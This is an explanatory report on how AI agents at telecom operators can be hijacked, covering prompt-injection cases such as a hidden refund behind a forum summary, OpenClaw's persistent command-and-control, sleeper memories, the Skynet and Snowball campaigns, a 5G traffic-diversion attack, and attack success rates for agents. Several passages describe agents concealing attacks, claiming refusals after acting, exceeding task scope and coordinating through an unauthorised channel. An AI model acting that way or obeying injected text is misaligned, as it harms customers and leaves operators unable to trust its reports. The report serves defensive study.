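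Summarising a thread requires only permission to read it, but this agent could also change orders, and the order tool accepted a refund that the company's rules did not allow. The user received a good summary and had no reason to check the orders. Finance staff might have found the refund later, but they would have seen a change by an authorised account, with no obvious link to the forum thread.

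The researchers chose this case to illustrate the attack, so it shows that a covert refund is possible but not how often one would succeed. No customer or operator lost money.

### Permitted by the account but outside the task

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) calls an agent in this state a "hijacked authorized agent". The paper is about high-performance computing, where many research groups share a supercomputer and an agent often works through a researcher's account. Li defines a hijacked agent as one that acts outside its assigned task because of something it read during ordinary work, even though the account and the agent's tool settings permit each action.

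Li gives the example of an agent investigating a failed job in project A for a researcher who also belongs to project B. Hidden text in a log leads the agent to read project B's files, and the system records the researcher opening files that they are allowed to open. Li's position paper reports no measurements, but its reasoning applies directly to subscriber data.

A customer-service account usually needs access to every subscriber's record, because any subscriber might call. If an agent uses such an account, a permission check will pass for every record. A researcher may belong to three or four projects, while a telecom agent may be able to open millions of records, so its permissions are an even weaker guide to what its current task requires.

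Whether a lookup is legitimate depends on the ticket the agent is working on. An agent that opens a customer's record to deal with her complaint is doing its job, but it probably isn't if it opens the same record while working on somebody else's router fault. The database may record the two lookups identically. Li points out that logs cannot show what a task was for unless the agent's software records the task's purpose and links each action to it.

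The definition only partly matches covert malicious activity. It does not require the assigned work to continue, so it also covers a repurposed agent that stays within its account's permissions. Li assumes that the attacker has not altered the model, which excludes backdoored models. An attacker can also do harm within the agent's assigned task, for example through an insecure repair, which uses the same access as a secure one.

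Some tasks have no clear limits either. Li asks how users can specify the scope of exploratory scientific work. Fault-finding poses the same problem, because an agent may have good reason to check whether other customers have lost service. The scope of a billing query about one customer is much easier to define.

### Once, repeatedly or on a trigger

The refund took a single hidden action. After that, the attacker needed nothing more from the agent, so restarting it would have made no difference.

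An attacker can keep an agent working for them across restarts by using something that persists, such as a poisoned tool or an altered memory. They could instead keep filing tickets that contain hidden instructions, but each ticket would add to the evidence against them.

A conditional backdoor stays inactive until a trigger appears, and it can be outside the model. In a simulated office system, Chen and colleagues planted a destructive command in a skill and altered a tool so that the agent would use that skill when it encountered a certain keyword. An email containing the keyword then triggered the command, which deleted personal files on a large scale.

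A false memory can lie dormant in the same way. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studied such "sleeper" memories outside telecoms and found that models differed widely in susceptibility. When the goal was commercial manipulation, the rate was 6.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 45 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 48.3 per cent for DeepSeek-v4.

In a hypothetical attack on a telecom network, the trigger could be a particular phone number. The agent would handle everyone else's tickets correctly, so an operator could test it on 10,000 ordinary tickets without finding anything wrong. If the trigger makes the agent delete data or stop working, the attack becomes obvious, but it may be too late to prevent the damage.

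### One extra lookup for every fifty tickets

An attacker's continuing activity might look small to an operator. Suppose an agent handles 5,000 tickets a day and looks up one customer for each, and an attacker makes it carry out one hidden lookup for every 50 tickets. That would add 100 lookups a day, an increase of 2%.

| | Normal | With hidden lookups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets per day | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
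| Lookups per day | 5,000 | 5,100 | 100 (2%) |
| Lookups over 30 days | 150,000 | 153,000 | 3,000 (2%) |

Service metrics such as tickets closed, time per ticket and repeat complaints would barely change, because the agent is still doing all of its normal work. If a lookup takes half a second, the hidden lookups add a hundredth of a second to the average ticket.

The extra lookups raise the total, but the operator has to distinguish the increase from normal variation. If customers reported faults independently and at a constant average rate, the daily total of about 5,000 would typically vary by about 71 in either direction (the square root of 5,000), so 100 extra lookups in a day would not look unusual. Over 30 days, the total of 150,000 would typically vary by about 390, so 3,000 extra lookups would stand out clearly.

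Ticket numbers change with storms, weekends and price rises, often by much more than 2 per cent, and the operator does not know what the total would have been without the attack. If the hidden lookups began before the operator started measuring, the baseline would already include them.

Dividing lookups by tickets removes much of this variation. In the example, the ratio rises from 1.00 to 1.02, which would be suspicious if the agent always made one lookup per ticket. But a real agent may look up one customer twice and handle another ticket without a lookup, so a new model or a different mix of faults can also change the ratio. Comparing each lookup with the customer named on its ticket would be a much more direct check.

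A poisoned lookup tool could copy the records that the agent opens for legitimate reasons, 5,000 a day in this example, without causing any extra lookups. The attacker would have less choice over whose data they received, because they would mostly have to wait for people to file tickets.

Hidden lookups at this rate are too slow to steal a whole customer database. The T-Mobile breaches affected more than 100 million accounts, and 100 lookups a day would take about 2,700 years to cover that many. But the same rate would let an attacker check on 100 chosen people every day, enough to spy on officials or journalists.

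The attacker also has to get the information out of the operator's systems. Li warns that an agent could disclose protected data through an approved channel, such as its ordinary requests to the company that provides the model. The transfer still gives the operator another chance to notice the attack.

### What an attacker would gain

What an attacker gains depends on the agent's tools. A customer-service agent can usually look up names, addresses, phone numbers and account details. If it can also read call records, the attacker can see whom a person called and when, but can't hear the calls. Location data is more likely to come from an agent with access to the core network, which tracks each phone's approximate location so that it can deliver calls.

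Agents may also gather information that no database holds in one place. Kong and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could build a profile of a user's behaviour from what the user tells it over many sessions. They discuss agents in general, but a telecom assistant that remembers past conversations could profile customers in the same way.

If the agent can edit customer accounts, the attacker can use it to take them over. For example, the agent could move a customer's phone number to the attacker's SIM card, and the attacker would then receive the customer's calls and text messages, including security codes from banks. Chen and colleagues include this kind of takeover among the risks in their telecom simulation, along with fraudulent charges, altered bills and improper refunds.

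Their list also includes misusing tickets, such as closing them early or inventing notes about how a fault was resolved. This could help an attacker hide other activity, because it would corrupt the records the operator uses to check whether the agent did its job.

Reading data is generally harder to notice than changing it. A customer whose number moves to another SIM card loses service and will probably complain within hours. A fraudulent refund appears in the accounts. But a customer cannot tell that an agent has opened their record, so an attacker who only wants information has a better chance of staying unnoticed for months.

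### Salt Typhoon and the value of long, quiet access

Intrusions at telecom operators show how valuable this kind of access can be. Security companies use the name Salt Typhoon for a group of hackers linked to the Chinese state. The group compromised major American operators, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*. Anne Neuberger, a national security adviser in the Biden administration, said the group had recorded phone conversations of "very senior" political figures.

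The attackers broke into routers and other network equipment, mostly through publicly known flaws, and the intrusions did not involve captured AI agents. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and partners from 12 other countries, describes their methods. It dates the activity, which partly overlaps with what companies call Salt Typhoon, back to at least 2021. It also states that the stolen telecom data could let Chinese intelligence services identify and track their targets' communications and movements around the world.

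Some of the methods closely resemble covert malicious activity by an agent. The attackers configured some routers to send copies of traffic elsewhere while continuing their normal work. They also changed access rules and created encrypted connections that blended in with ordinary traffic. Some devices logged the attackers' actions as coming from a local address.

An advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI reports that the attackers also used credentials belonging to automated systems, including systems that back up router configurations. With these credentials, they could find and enter other devices. An AI agent that collects configurations or repairs routers would need similar access, so the same kind of attacker would probably be interested in agents, although the advisory does not report any attempt to capture one.

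The group can also stay hidden for a long time. ITPro reports that it remained in the networks of the US National Guard for almost a year. In 2026 Norway's Police Security Service said the group had also attacked organisations in Norway. According to ITPro's *Security expert warns Salt Typhoon is becoming 'more dangerous'*, the service did not disclose which ones or how long the attackers kept their access. These cases show that attackers want long access to communications networks and can get it without an AI agent, but not that an agent would give them access for as long.

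### Is covert activity harder to notice than repurposing?

Other things being equal, a covert agent should be harder to notice than a repurposed one. When a repurposed agent abandons a fault, the site stays down and customers keep complaining, which gives the operator a reason to investigate. A covert agent repairs the site, so the operator doesn't get that warning. This is inferred from how the two patterns work, as neither Li nor Chen and colleagues measured how long operators take to notice each of them.

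How much attention a compromised agent attracts also depends on what the attacker has it do. A covert agent that moves phone numbers to new SIM cards will quickly cause complaints, even if it closes every ticket. A repurposed agent that only reads records and falsely marks a few minor tickets as resolved might attract less attention.

Tests outside telecoms show that agents often fail to hide what they have done. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final reply met certain criteria, which always included concealing the attack. When agents carried out the action, their replies met the criteria in between about 24 per cent of runs (Claude Opus 4.5) and about 53 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Pro). In the other runs, the reply gave some sign of the attack or failed to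 meet another criterion, such as a requirement to give a false justification.

Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The models are also no longer the newest. The organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In a smaller set of tests, *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) also found that the share of successful attacks that stay hidden from the user varies widely between models and types of attack.

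An agent's reply may reveal the attack, but when the agent handles tickets automatically, that reply may go straight into a closed ticket without anyone reading it. The reply can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it in their reply. An engineer who read only the refusal would think the agent had blocked the attack.

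Narrow permissions limit covert activity much more reliably. If an agent can open only the record of the customer named on its current ticket, it cannot make the 100 extra lookups in the example, even if an attacker fully controls it. The forum agent could not have issued a refund without access to orders. However, an agent with narrow permissions can still misuse the data and settings its task requires.

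Action logs can help investigators if the attacker cannot alter them, because each hidden lookup by the agent leaves an entry, even if nobody reads it at the time. But one agent's log may not be enough in a system of several agents. Li describes a case where one agent writes a file, another reads protected data and a third sends information to an approved model provider. Each log might look ordinary on its own. A poisoned tool that copies data through its own code might leave nothing unusual in the agent's log.

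The agent's unreliability is a problem for the attacker too. It may look up the wrong person, mention the hidden task in a ticket or do its assigned work so badly that an engineer investigates. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already succeeded, many of them failed against the same model. This matters most for continuing activity, which has to work repeatedly. If an agent made a visible mistake in one of every 1,000 hidden lookups, it would have a 95 per cent chance of making at least one over the 3,000 lookups in the example.

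An operator would still have to recognise the mistake as a sign of an attack. An engineer who has seen uncompromised agents make similar mistakes may correct the ticket without investigating further.

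## How can an agent be turned over completely to an attacker's instructions?

An attacker who doesn't need the agent to keep up its assigned work can use all of it. Suppose an agent that handles faults for a whole region reads a ticket containing hidden instructions. Repurposing it takes up to three steps:

1. The attacker's instructions replace the agent's goal. "Find out why this site is down" becomes, for example, "collect the configuration of every router you can reach". The operator's standing instructions may still be part of the agent's input, but the agent no longer acts on them.
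2. The attacker sets up a way to send further instructions, such as a web page that the agent checks regularly. Security specialists call this command and control.
3. The agent pursues the new goal with its usual tools and credentials. The routers accept its requests because its account is genuine.

An attacker who wants only one action can skip the second step. The most detailed public demonstration of all three steps comes from outside telecoms.

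### A web page that gave lasting control of an assistant

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers to manage calendars, browse the web and run system commands. McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, showed how to take control of it with one web page. They published the attack in February through HiddenLayer, an AI security company. It works like this:

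1. A user asks OpenClaw to summarise a page that contains hidden instructions. The hidden text imitates the markers that OpenClaw uses for the model's own reasoning, which makes the model more likely to follow it.
2. The model runs a command that downloads and starts the attacker's script. OpenClaw does not ask the user to approve this.
3. The script adds instructions to a file that OpenClaw copies into the model's standing instructions at the start of every chat.
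4. By default, the model carries out the tasks in that file every 30 minutes. The added text tells it to visit the attacker's server, look for new tasks and perform them.

The researchers then used this channel to steal the user's keys and tokens, which OpenClaw stored unencrypted. Starting a new chat does not end the attack, because the altered file is still there. McCauley and colleagues trace this to a design that lets the agent edit its own standing instructions, and recommend requiring the user's approval for any change to them.

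MITRE, an American non-profit, covers this technique in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry, *AI Agent* (AML.T0108), describes how attackers can use an agent on a victim's system for command and control. They change its behaviour through prompt injection and can keep control by altering its configuration or memory. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent*, a third-party copy of the catalogue's data, links the entry to the HiddenLayer demonstration, which it lists as an exercise. Researchers at another company, Zenity, also gained lasting control of OpenClaw through indirect prompt injection. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw or Open Door?*, stresses that they did not exploit a software flaw, so there was no single bug to patch.

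Attackers can use remote control either for covert malicious activity or to repurpose the agent. OpenClaw could keep answering its user between visits to the attacker's server, and according to the ATLAS entry, attackers may tell an agent not to report what it does for them. McCauley and colleagues also showed repurposing in a simpler test, where hidden text made the model ignore the user's request, run a program and reply with nonsense.

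A telecom agent may be harder to control this way. OpenClaw's default settings give the model broad access to a computer and the internet, while an agent with ten narrow tools and no internet access could not run the script or visit the server. The attacker might be able to use the ticketing system instead, by sending instructions in new tickets and reading the results in the replies to the customer. This is hypothetical, but MITRE's *AI Service API* describes a similar technique, in which attackers hide commands and results in an AI service's normal traffic.

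### One-time diversion and lasting control

With a one-time diversion, the attacker has to write the whole attack in advance, often without knowing what tools the agent has or how the operator names its sites. If the agent lacks the right tool, the attack fails and the attacker may never find out why. Restarting the agent ends the diversion but doesn't undo any changes the agent made to router settings.

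An attacker with lasting control can have the agent list its tools and the systems it can reach, then choose a target and try something else if a command fails. They can also wait for a better moment, such as a holiday when few engineers are on duty.

The channel leaves evidence, though. An agent that checks for tasks every 30 minutes contacts the attacker's server 48 times a day, and the altered file shows how the attacker kept control. A one-time diversion leaves only the text that diverted the agent and a record of the agent's actions. For an attacker who wants to cause a single outage, lasting control may not be worth the risk.

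### How one redirected agent could influence others

An attacker who has repurposed one agent can use its messages to give tasks to other agents. The damage could spread much further if the attacker also told each recipient to pass the instructions on.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each redirected agent sends the instructions to five others, no two agents message the same recipient, and 30 per cent of recipients comply. Each redirected agent then redirects 1.5 more on average, and the tenth round of messages alone would redirect about 58 agents. If each agent could message only three others, it would redirect 0.9 on average, and the spread would die out after reaching about ten agents, including the first. An operator can therefore stop the spread without making every agent immune, by limiting which agents can contact each other or by making recipients less likely to comply.

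There are several ways to make recipients less likely to comply:

- An executor agent can accept tasks only from its own planner.
- Agents can return results in fixed fields, such as a port number and a fault code, which leave no room for instructions.
- A recipient can check a claim against the router itself before acting on it.

Keeping agents' memories separate also helps stop one compromised agent from redirecting others. In its investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) found that the assistant stores web text, its user's commands and the output of third-party skills in the same way, without marking how far each should be trusted. Agents sharing such a memory would be unable to tell a compromised agent's note from an operator's instruction. An agent that obeys a compromised agent's request can still use only its own permissions, so the danger is greatest when an agent with few permissions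 can send requests to one with many.

McCauley and colleagues argue that one effective injection in a popular forum on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than 1.5 million registered, could give an attacker access to potentially millions of them. That is an upper limit, because each agent would have to read the post and follow it, and some accounts may belong to people posing as agents. Identity checks also have limits. Moltbook's database exposed the agents' secret keys, so anyone could have posted as any agent.

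The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is better evidence that agents can influence each other. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 took part in activity involving Hugging Face. No outside attacker was involved, and the agents were all working on hacking exercises, so they had reason to use each other's discoveries. Agents with different jobs might pay less attention to an attacker's message.

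### What the attacker can do depends on the agent's access

An agent in the radio access network could cause outages over a wide area. If it can switch cells off at night to save power, an attacker could make it use the same commands to switch off every cell it manages at midday. It could also reduce transmission power at hundreds of sites, leaving gaps in coverage and overloading neighbouring sites. If a change also cut the link through which the operator manages a site, engineers would have to travel there to restore it. There appears to be no published test in which a language-model agent caused such an outage, so these scenarios are inferred from the functions such an agent would control. The scale would depend on how many sites the agent's account covers and how many it can change at once.

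An attacker who controls an operations agent may be able to reach many other systems, because the agent often needs access to tickets, the equipment inventory, routers and cloud servers. If the agent can also read files that contain passwords, the attacker can use them to get into more systems.

An attacker can also use a privileged account to gain more privileges. *Zero-Day Exploitation of Vulnerability (CVE-2026-20245) in Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN Manager* (Sng, Boonyakarn and colleagues, 2026) describes an intruder at a service provider who compromised an administrator's account on Cisco software that manages wide-area networks, then used a previously unknown flaw to gain complete control of the system. An attacker who controlled an AI agent with a similar account could try the same thing, though no agent was hijacked in this case.

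A compromised agent in the core network could disconnect subscribers or change how the network handles their traffic, if its tools allow it. Even if they don't, the agent may run on a machine that can reach other core components directly. What an attacker could do from that machine depends on how carefully those components check incoming messages.

### How trust inside the core extends an intruder's reach

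Many core network components do not carefully check the messages they receive from each other. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 84 previously unknown flaws in seven open-source 4G and 5G cores. Developers confirmed 83 of them. The researchers used iFinder, their own system of AI agents, which looks for missing checks in the code, consults the 3GPP specifications to see whether an earlier step already covers them, and then writes and runs an attack to confirm each flaw. The study did not test compromised telecom agents, but its results show what an intruder could do after reaching the core's internal connections.

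The flaws all arise because developers wrote the software for networks in which only trusted components could reach these connections. As a result, a component often acts on a message without checking that the message is complete, that its values make sense or that enough memory is available.

The most serious flaw lets an attacker divert a subscriber's traffic. In a 5G core, the session management function decides where a subscriber's data should go, and the user plane function forwards it. The user plane function follows a list of rules, each with an identifier and a priority. The attack goes as follows:

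1. The attacker reaches the connection between the two functions and introduces themselves to the user plane function as a controller.
2. The victim's phone connects, and the session management function installs a normal forwarding rule.
3. The attacker sends another rule with the same identifier, a higher priority and an instruction to forward the data to them.
4. The user plane function does not check that the identifier is unique. It applies the attacker's rule first and sends them the victim's outgoing traffic.

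Lin and colleagues carried out the whole attack in a testbed on OpenAirInterface, an open-source core. They also confirmed the flaw in two commercial 5G cores with default settings, working with a vendor in its laboratory. One vendor has fixed the flaw, and the other was still working on a fix when the study came out.

The attacker would receive only outgoing data, and apps encrypt much of it, so the attacker would often learn which services the victim used but not what the victim sent. The attacker would also have to forward the data to its destination, or the victim's connection would stop working.

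Most of the other flaws let an attacker crash part of the network. In the 4G version of the Open5GS core, for example, one badly formed request to create a session crashed the control part of the serving gateway, and the network then dropped the data tunnels between the gateway and the base stations. 70 of the 84 flaws were in the serving gateway and the 5G user plane function, which both handle subscribers' traffic.

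To exploit any of these flaws, an attacker must first get messages to the component. Lin and colleagues consider two routes. A cloud configuration mistake could expose an internal connection to the internet, or someone with an ordinary phone and a valid SIM could hide control messages in their own data traffic, which was feasible against five of the seven cores. An attacker might not need either route if a compromised agent inside the core could run arbitrary commands on a machine connected to the user plane function. The attacker might then divert traffic even though the agent had no tool for that purpose. An agent that could only call a few fixed tools could not send the forged rule.

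It is unclear how many commercial networks have such flaws. iFinder needs source code, so the researchers could only test the two commercial cores with attacks developed on open-source ones. Three worked: the diversion on both commercial cores, and two crashes on one. Lin called this "supporting evidence rather than a conclusion" in Help Net Security's *An AI tool found 84 flaws in 5G network software*. Developers had fixed 58 of the confirmed flaws by then, but three of the seven projects had released no fixes.

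Fierce Network's *AI agents expose 5G core security risks for telecom operators* points out that attackers could search for flaws in the same way. In an evaluation on two cores, iFinder took an average of about 12 minutes per core. It missed seven of 22 known flaws, and about a quarter of its reports were wrong, but an attacker may need only one usable flaw.

### Skynet: a search for AI systems to take over

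In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an attack tool that searches the internet for unprotected AI models and uses them to plan further attacks. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an exposed AI service, and the tool's operators sent the decoy their full instructions. These included a "Skynet" mode, in which the model was to keep attacking new targets without asking permission.

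The stolen model chooses each action, and the attackers' own software carries it out. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the attackers' instructions gave the model about 74 tools for jobs such as finding vulnerable servers, copying databases and controlling hijacked computers. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The model's owner pays for the computing, and the attackers stay anonymous.

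The captured instructions prove that somebody built such a tool and tried to run it on a model they did not own, but not that any attack succeeded. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* notes that the decoy did not execute the attackers' tools, and TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that Symantec gave no number of victims. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but Symantec does not attribute them all to this tool.

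Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three attackers who used the lab's decoy model servers to power their own hacking software between March and May 2026.

Taking over a model in this way differs from repurposing a telecom agent. An operator whose model server was exposed would pay for someone else's attacks, but the attackers would not automatically gain access to its routers. The tool also looked for MCP servers. An exposed MCP server with network tools would be much more dangerous, because attackers might be able to call those tools directly.

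Exposed agents combine both risks. McCauley and colleagues counted more than 17,000 OpenClaw gateways reachable from the internet. Most should have required authentication, but about a third were running versions with a known flaw that let an attacker execute commands. MITRE describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control pages and could collect credentials for connected applications and give the agent orders through its chat window.

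### Operation Snowball: an attacker's own agent inside a telecom provider

A campaign that became public in November 2026 reached a telecom company. Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malware, found an attacker's working directory unprotected on the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the directory held more than 70 session transcripts from an AI agent that had spent over two weeks attacking a European telecom provider and 13 organisations that the provider hosted.

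The attacker built the agent on the model DeepSeek Flash, with a prompt of about 78,000 characters that told it to treat any refusal as a malfunction. The attacker chose which part of the network to target and ruled out three machines, but left most of the work to the agent. Some of the attacker's messages were as short as "Go on".

The agent got in through a flaw in Cisco BroadWorks, a telephony platform, that Cisco had fixed in August. It then exploited much older flaws in two other programs, and one of those flaws gave it full control of a machine connected to several internal networks. When security software blocked one attack, the agent tried another approach without being told to. When the software blocked a tool for carrying hidden traffic, the agent wrote a replacement.

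The transcripts show the agent extracting passwords and private keys. It also reported reaching subscribers' billing records, millions of patient records in a database that still had its default password, and about 80 backups from systems that monitored the provider's business customers. Malbear did not say whether it had checked these claims with any victims, how much data left the network or whether the agent breached all 13 organisations. Some claims rest only on the agent's reports, which could be wrong. Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट* reports that on 10 November CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, added the BroadWorks flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting. The listing supports the account of how the agent got in, but not the agent's claims about the data.

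The agent belonged to the attacker from the start, and there is no sign that it took over any of the provider's agents, so Snowball was not a case of repurposing. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* reports that Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, said the agent had done exactly what its operator programmed it to do. If the transcripts are accurate, the campaign shows that an agent with little supervision can move between systems inside a real telecom provider.

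An attacker who repurposed the provider's own operations agent would have started inside the network with valid credentials and would not have needed the BroadWorks flaw. But they could have used only the tools the provider had given the agent, unless one of those tools could run arbitrary commands, and the agent's model might have refused some of their instructions.

### Faster harm, but more to notice

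Repurposing can do more harm in a short time than covert activity, because the attacker doesn't have to leave the agent time for its normal work or keep the results looking right. The operator has more to notice, since the agent abandons its work and acts unusually, but may not notice in time.

If an attacker took full control of an agent that handles 5,000 tickets a day, about 35 tickets would be waiting after ten minutes, which might not yet worry anyone on a busy day. If the agent could change one site's settings every two seconds, it could change 300 sites in that time.

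The missed work may be even smaller, because many systems start a separate run of the agent for each ticket. If only one run reads the hidden instructions, the attacker controls only that run, and the other 4,999 tickets proceed normally. An agent changing 300 sites when it was supposed to repair one would then be a much clearer warning than the single unfinished ticket.

Even clear warnings don't help if nobody acts on them. In Operation Snowball, security software blocked the agent at least twice, but the campaign lasted more than two weeks. It came to light because the attacker left their own files exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's report does not mention whether the provider had noticed anything by then.

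## How often do attacks on telecom agents succeed in tests?

The most detailed figures come from the simulation that produced the refund hidden behind a forum summary, not from a live network. Chen and colleagues attacked telecom agents whose users had made honest requests. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal, ranged from 12.8 per cent to 63.4 per cent, depending on the model and the software around it.

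### A simulated telecom company

The simulated agents mostly do customer-service work. They look up subscribers, answer billing questions, change accounts and orders, handle tickets and outages, book technicians and send notifications. Chen and colleagues sorted this work into 11 types of ordinary task and measured how many tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

The attacks fall into 11 risk categories based on T-Mobile's customer policies, 3GPP's security specifications and American security guidance. Four cover personal data: email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, and bundles of several details. The other seven are leaked credentials, account takeover, financial fraud, tampering with billing records, network intrusion, misuse of tickets and improper refunds.

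In a direct attack, the user is the attacker. In an indirect attack, the user is honest, but someone else has planted instructions in a forum thread, a tool description or a skill. Indirect attacks are the better test of a compromised agent because the agent has a legitimate task, which it can either continue or abandon.

The researchers built the attacks as follows:

1. An automated attacker called DTap-Red receives a goal, such as refunding a particular order, and writes an attack.
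2. It tries the attack on a stand-in agent that runs GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's agent software.
3. A program called a judge checks whether the attack achieved the goal. If not, DTap-Red revises the attack, for up to ten rounds.
4. The researchers select from the attacks that worked and run them, unchanged, on the agents they want to compare.

People wrote a separate judge for each goal. The judge for the refund can check whether the simulated order system now lists the order as refunded, and the judge for a leak can check whether the agent's reply contains the customer's address. These checks are more reliable than asking a language model to read a transcript and decide whether an attack worked.

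### Results with honest users

The last two columns of this table are averages calculated from the results for each category, which cover eight of the ten agents.

| Model and agent software | Ordinary tasks completed | Indirect ASR | Personal data (4 categories) | Everything else (7 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 89.3% | 12.8% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 68.2% | 17.6% | 0% | 27.7% |
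| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 65.5% | 19.9% | 0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 71.8% | 20.8% | 47.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 75.5% | 42.3% | 70.0% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 71.8% | 43.3% | 82.5% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 71.8% | 49.5% | 80.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI Agents SDK | 65.0% | 53.1% | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 66.4% | 54.7% | 90.0% | 34.5% |
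| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenClaw | 93.8% | 63.4% | – | – |

An agent's skill at ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both completed about nine in ten ordinary tasks in the same software, but attacks on DeepSeek succeeded about five times as often as attacks on GPT-5.5.

The eight agents with detailed results answered nearly all forum questions but completed only 50 to 60 per cent of billing tasks. An agent that can't reliably correct a bill may also fail when an attacker wants it to falsify one, so a low attack success rate can partly reflect incompetence. For example, in Chen and colleagues' simulations of 14 industries and types of work, GPT-OSS-120B went along with most attacks but often failed to finish them.

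### What the averages hide

The overall attack success rate (ASR) is the unweighted mean of the rates for the 11 categories. For GPT-5.4 it is 20.8 per cent, but hardly any of the model's category rates are near that figure. GPT-5.4 leaked email addresses in 70 per cent of the attacks that sought them and phone numbers in 80 per cent. Outside personal data, its rate was 20 per cent for financial fraud and at most 5 per cent for every other category.

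Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code has a similar overall rate but nearly the opposite weaknesses. It leaked no personal data, but it made improper refunds in 42.9 per cent of attempts and allowed account takeovers in 36.4 per cent. On these results, an operator worried about a stolen customer database would prefer Opus 4.6, while one worried about criminals moving phone numbers to new SIM cards would prefer GPT-5.4, which allowed takeovers in 4.5 per cent of attempts.

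The choice of average affects which of the two models looks safer. The percentages fit a test with ten attacks in each of six categories and between 20 and 23 in each of the other five, or 166 in total. On those counts, if every attack is weighted equally, 25 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 (15 per cent) and 38 against Opus 4.6 (23 per cent), which reverses their order. Neither average reflects how often real attackers would try each kind of attack or how much harm it would do.

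The success rates for each category are also imprecise because each contains so few attacks. Seven successes in ten attempts give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 40 to 89 per cent for the true rate.

Some results are suspiciously similar. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 and the older Sonnet 4.5 have exactly the same rate in five of the seven categories outside personal data. The refund rate of 42.9 per cent also appears for Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw and for Gemini 3 Pro in Google's software. Every agent faced the same attacks, so certain attacks may beat all of these models. One or two matches could plausibly be coincidence, and a mistake in compiling the results is also possible. Chen and colleagues don't address the matches in any of their six findings from the telecom tests. If the numbers are right, over 90 per cent of the difference in overall ASR between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 comes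 from personal data, and Opus 4.6 is hardly any better at resisting the other attacks.

Network intrusion is the category closest to the outages and diverted traffic an attacker could cause with a repurposed agent. It covers unauthorised access to network functions and management systems, and unauthorised changes to radio settings. If the results follow the order in which Chen and colleagues define their categories, these attacks succeeded in 5 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.4, 10 per cent against the Claude models and 20 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro. Against GPT-5.2, the rate was 15 per cent in OpenAI's software and 50 per cent in OpenClaw, although the model's overall attack success rate was almost the same in both. The agents' ordinary work was all on the customer-service side, so these rates may not apply to an agent that configures routers.

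### When the user is the attacker

Chen and colleagues describe a direct attack on an agent running GPT-5.2. The attacker claims to be an internal billing specialist who is reconciling records for an audit and has already verified the customer's identity in another system. The agent looks up the customer and gives the attacker their name, email address, phone number and postal address. The attacker uses only a plausible lie, without altering any tool or planting any text.

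The researchers also gave the agents the same malicious goals as plain requests, without a cover story.

| Model and agent software | ASR, plain request | ASR, optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 7.2% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 11.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.9% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 10.8% | 22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 12.1% | 23.5% |
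| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 12.2% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 19.6% | 41.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest attack success rate for plain requests but the second highest for optimised attacks. An operator who tested a customer-service agent only by typing in forbidden requests would therefore badly underestimate its vulnerability.

Direct tests can also miss weaknesses to indirect attacks. Gemini 3 Pro leaked no personal data in the optimised direct attacks, but it did so in 70 to 100 per cent of indirect attempts, depending on the type of data. A stranger asking for a customer's address is an obvious warning sign, but looking up and passing on the same address can seem like part of the job when the agent is doing legitimate work for someone else.

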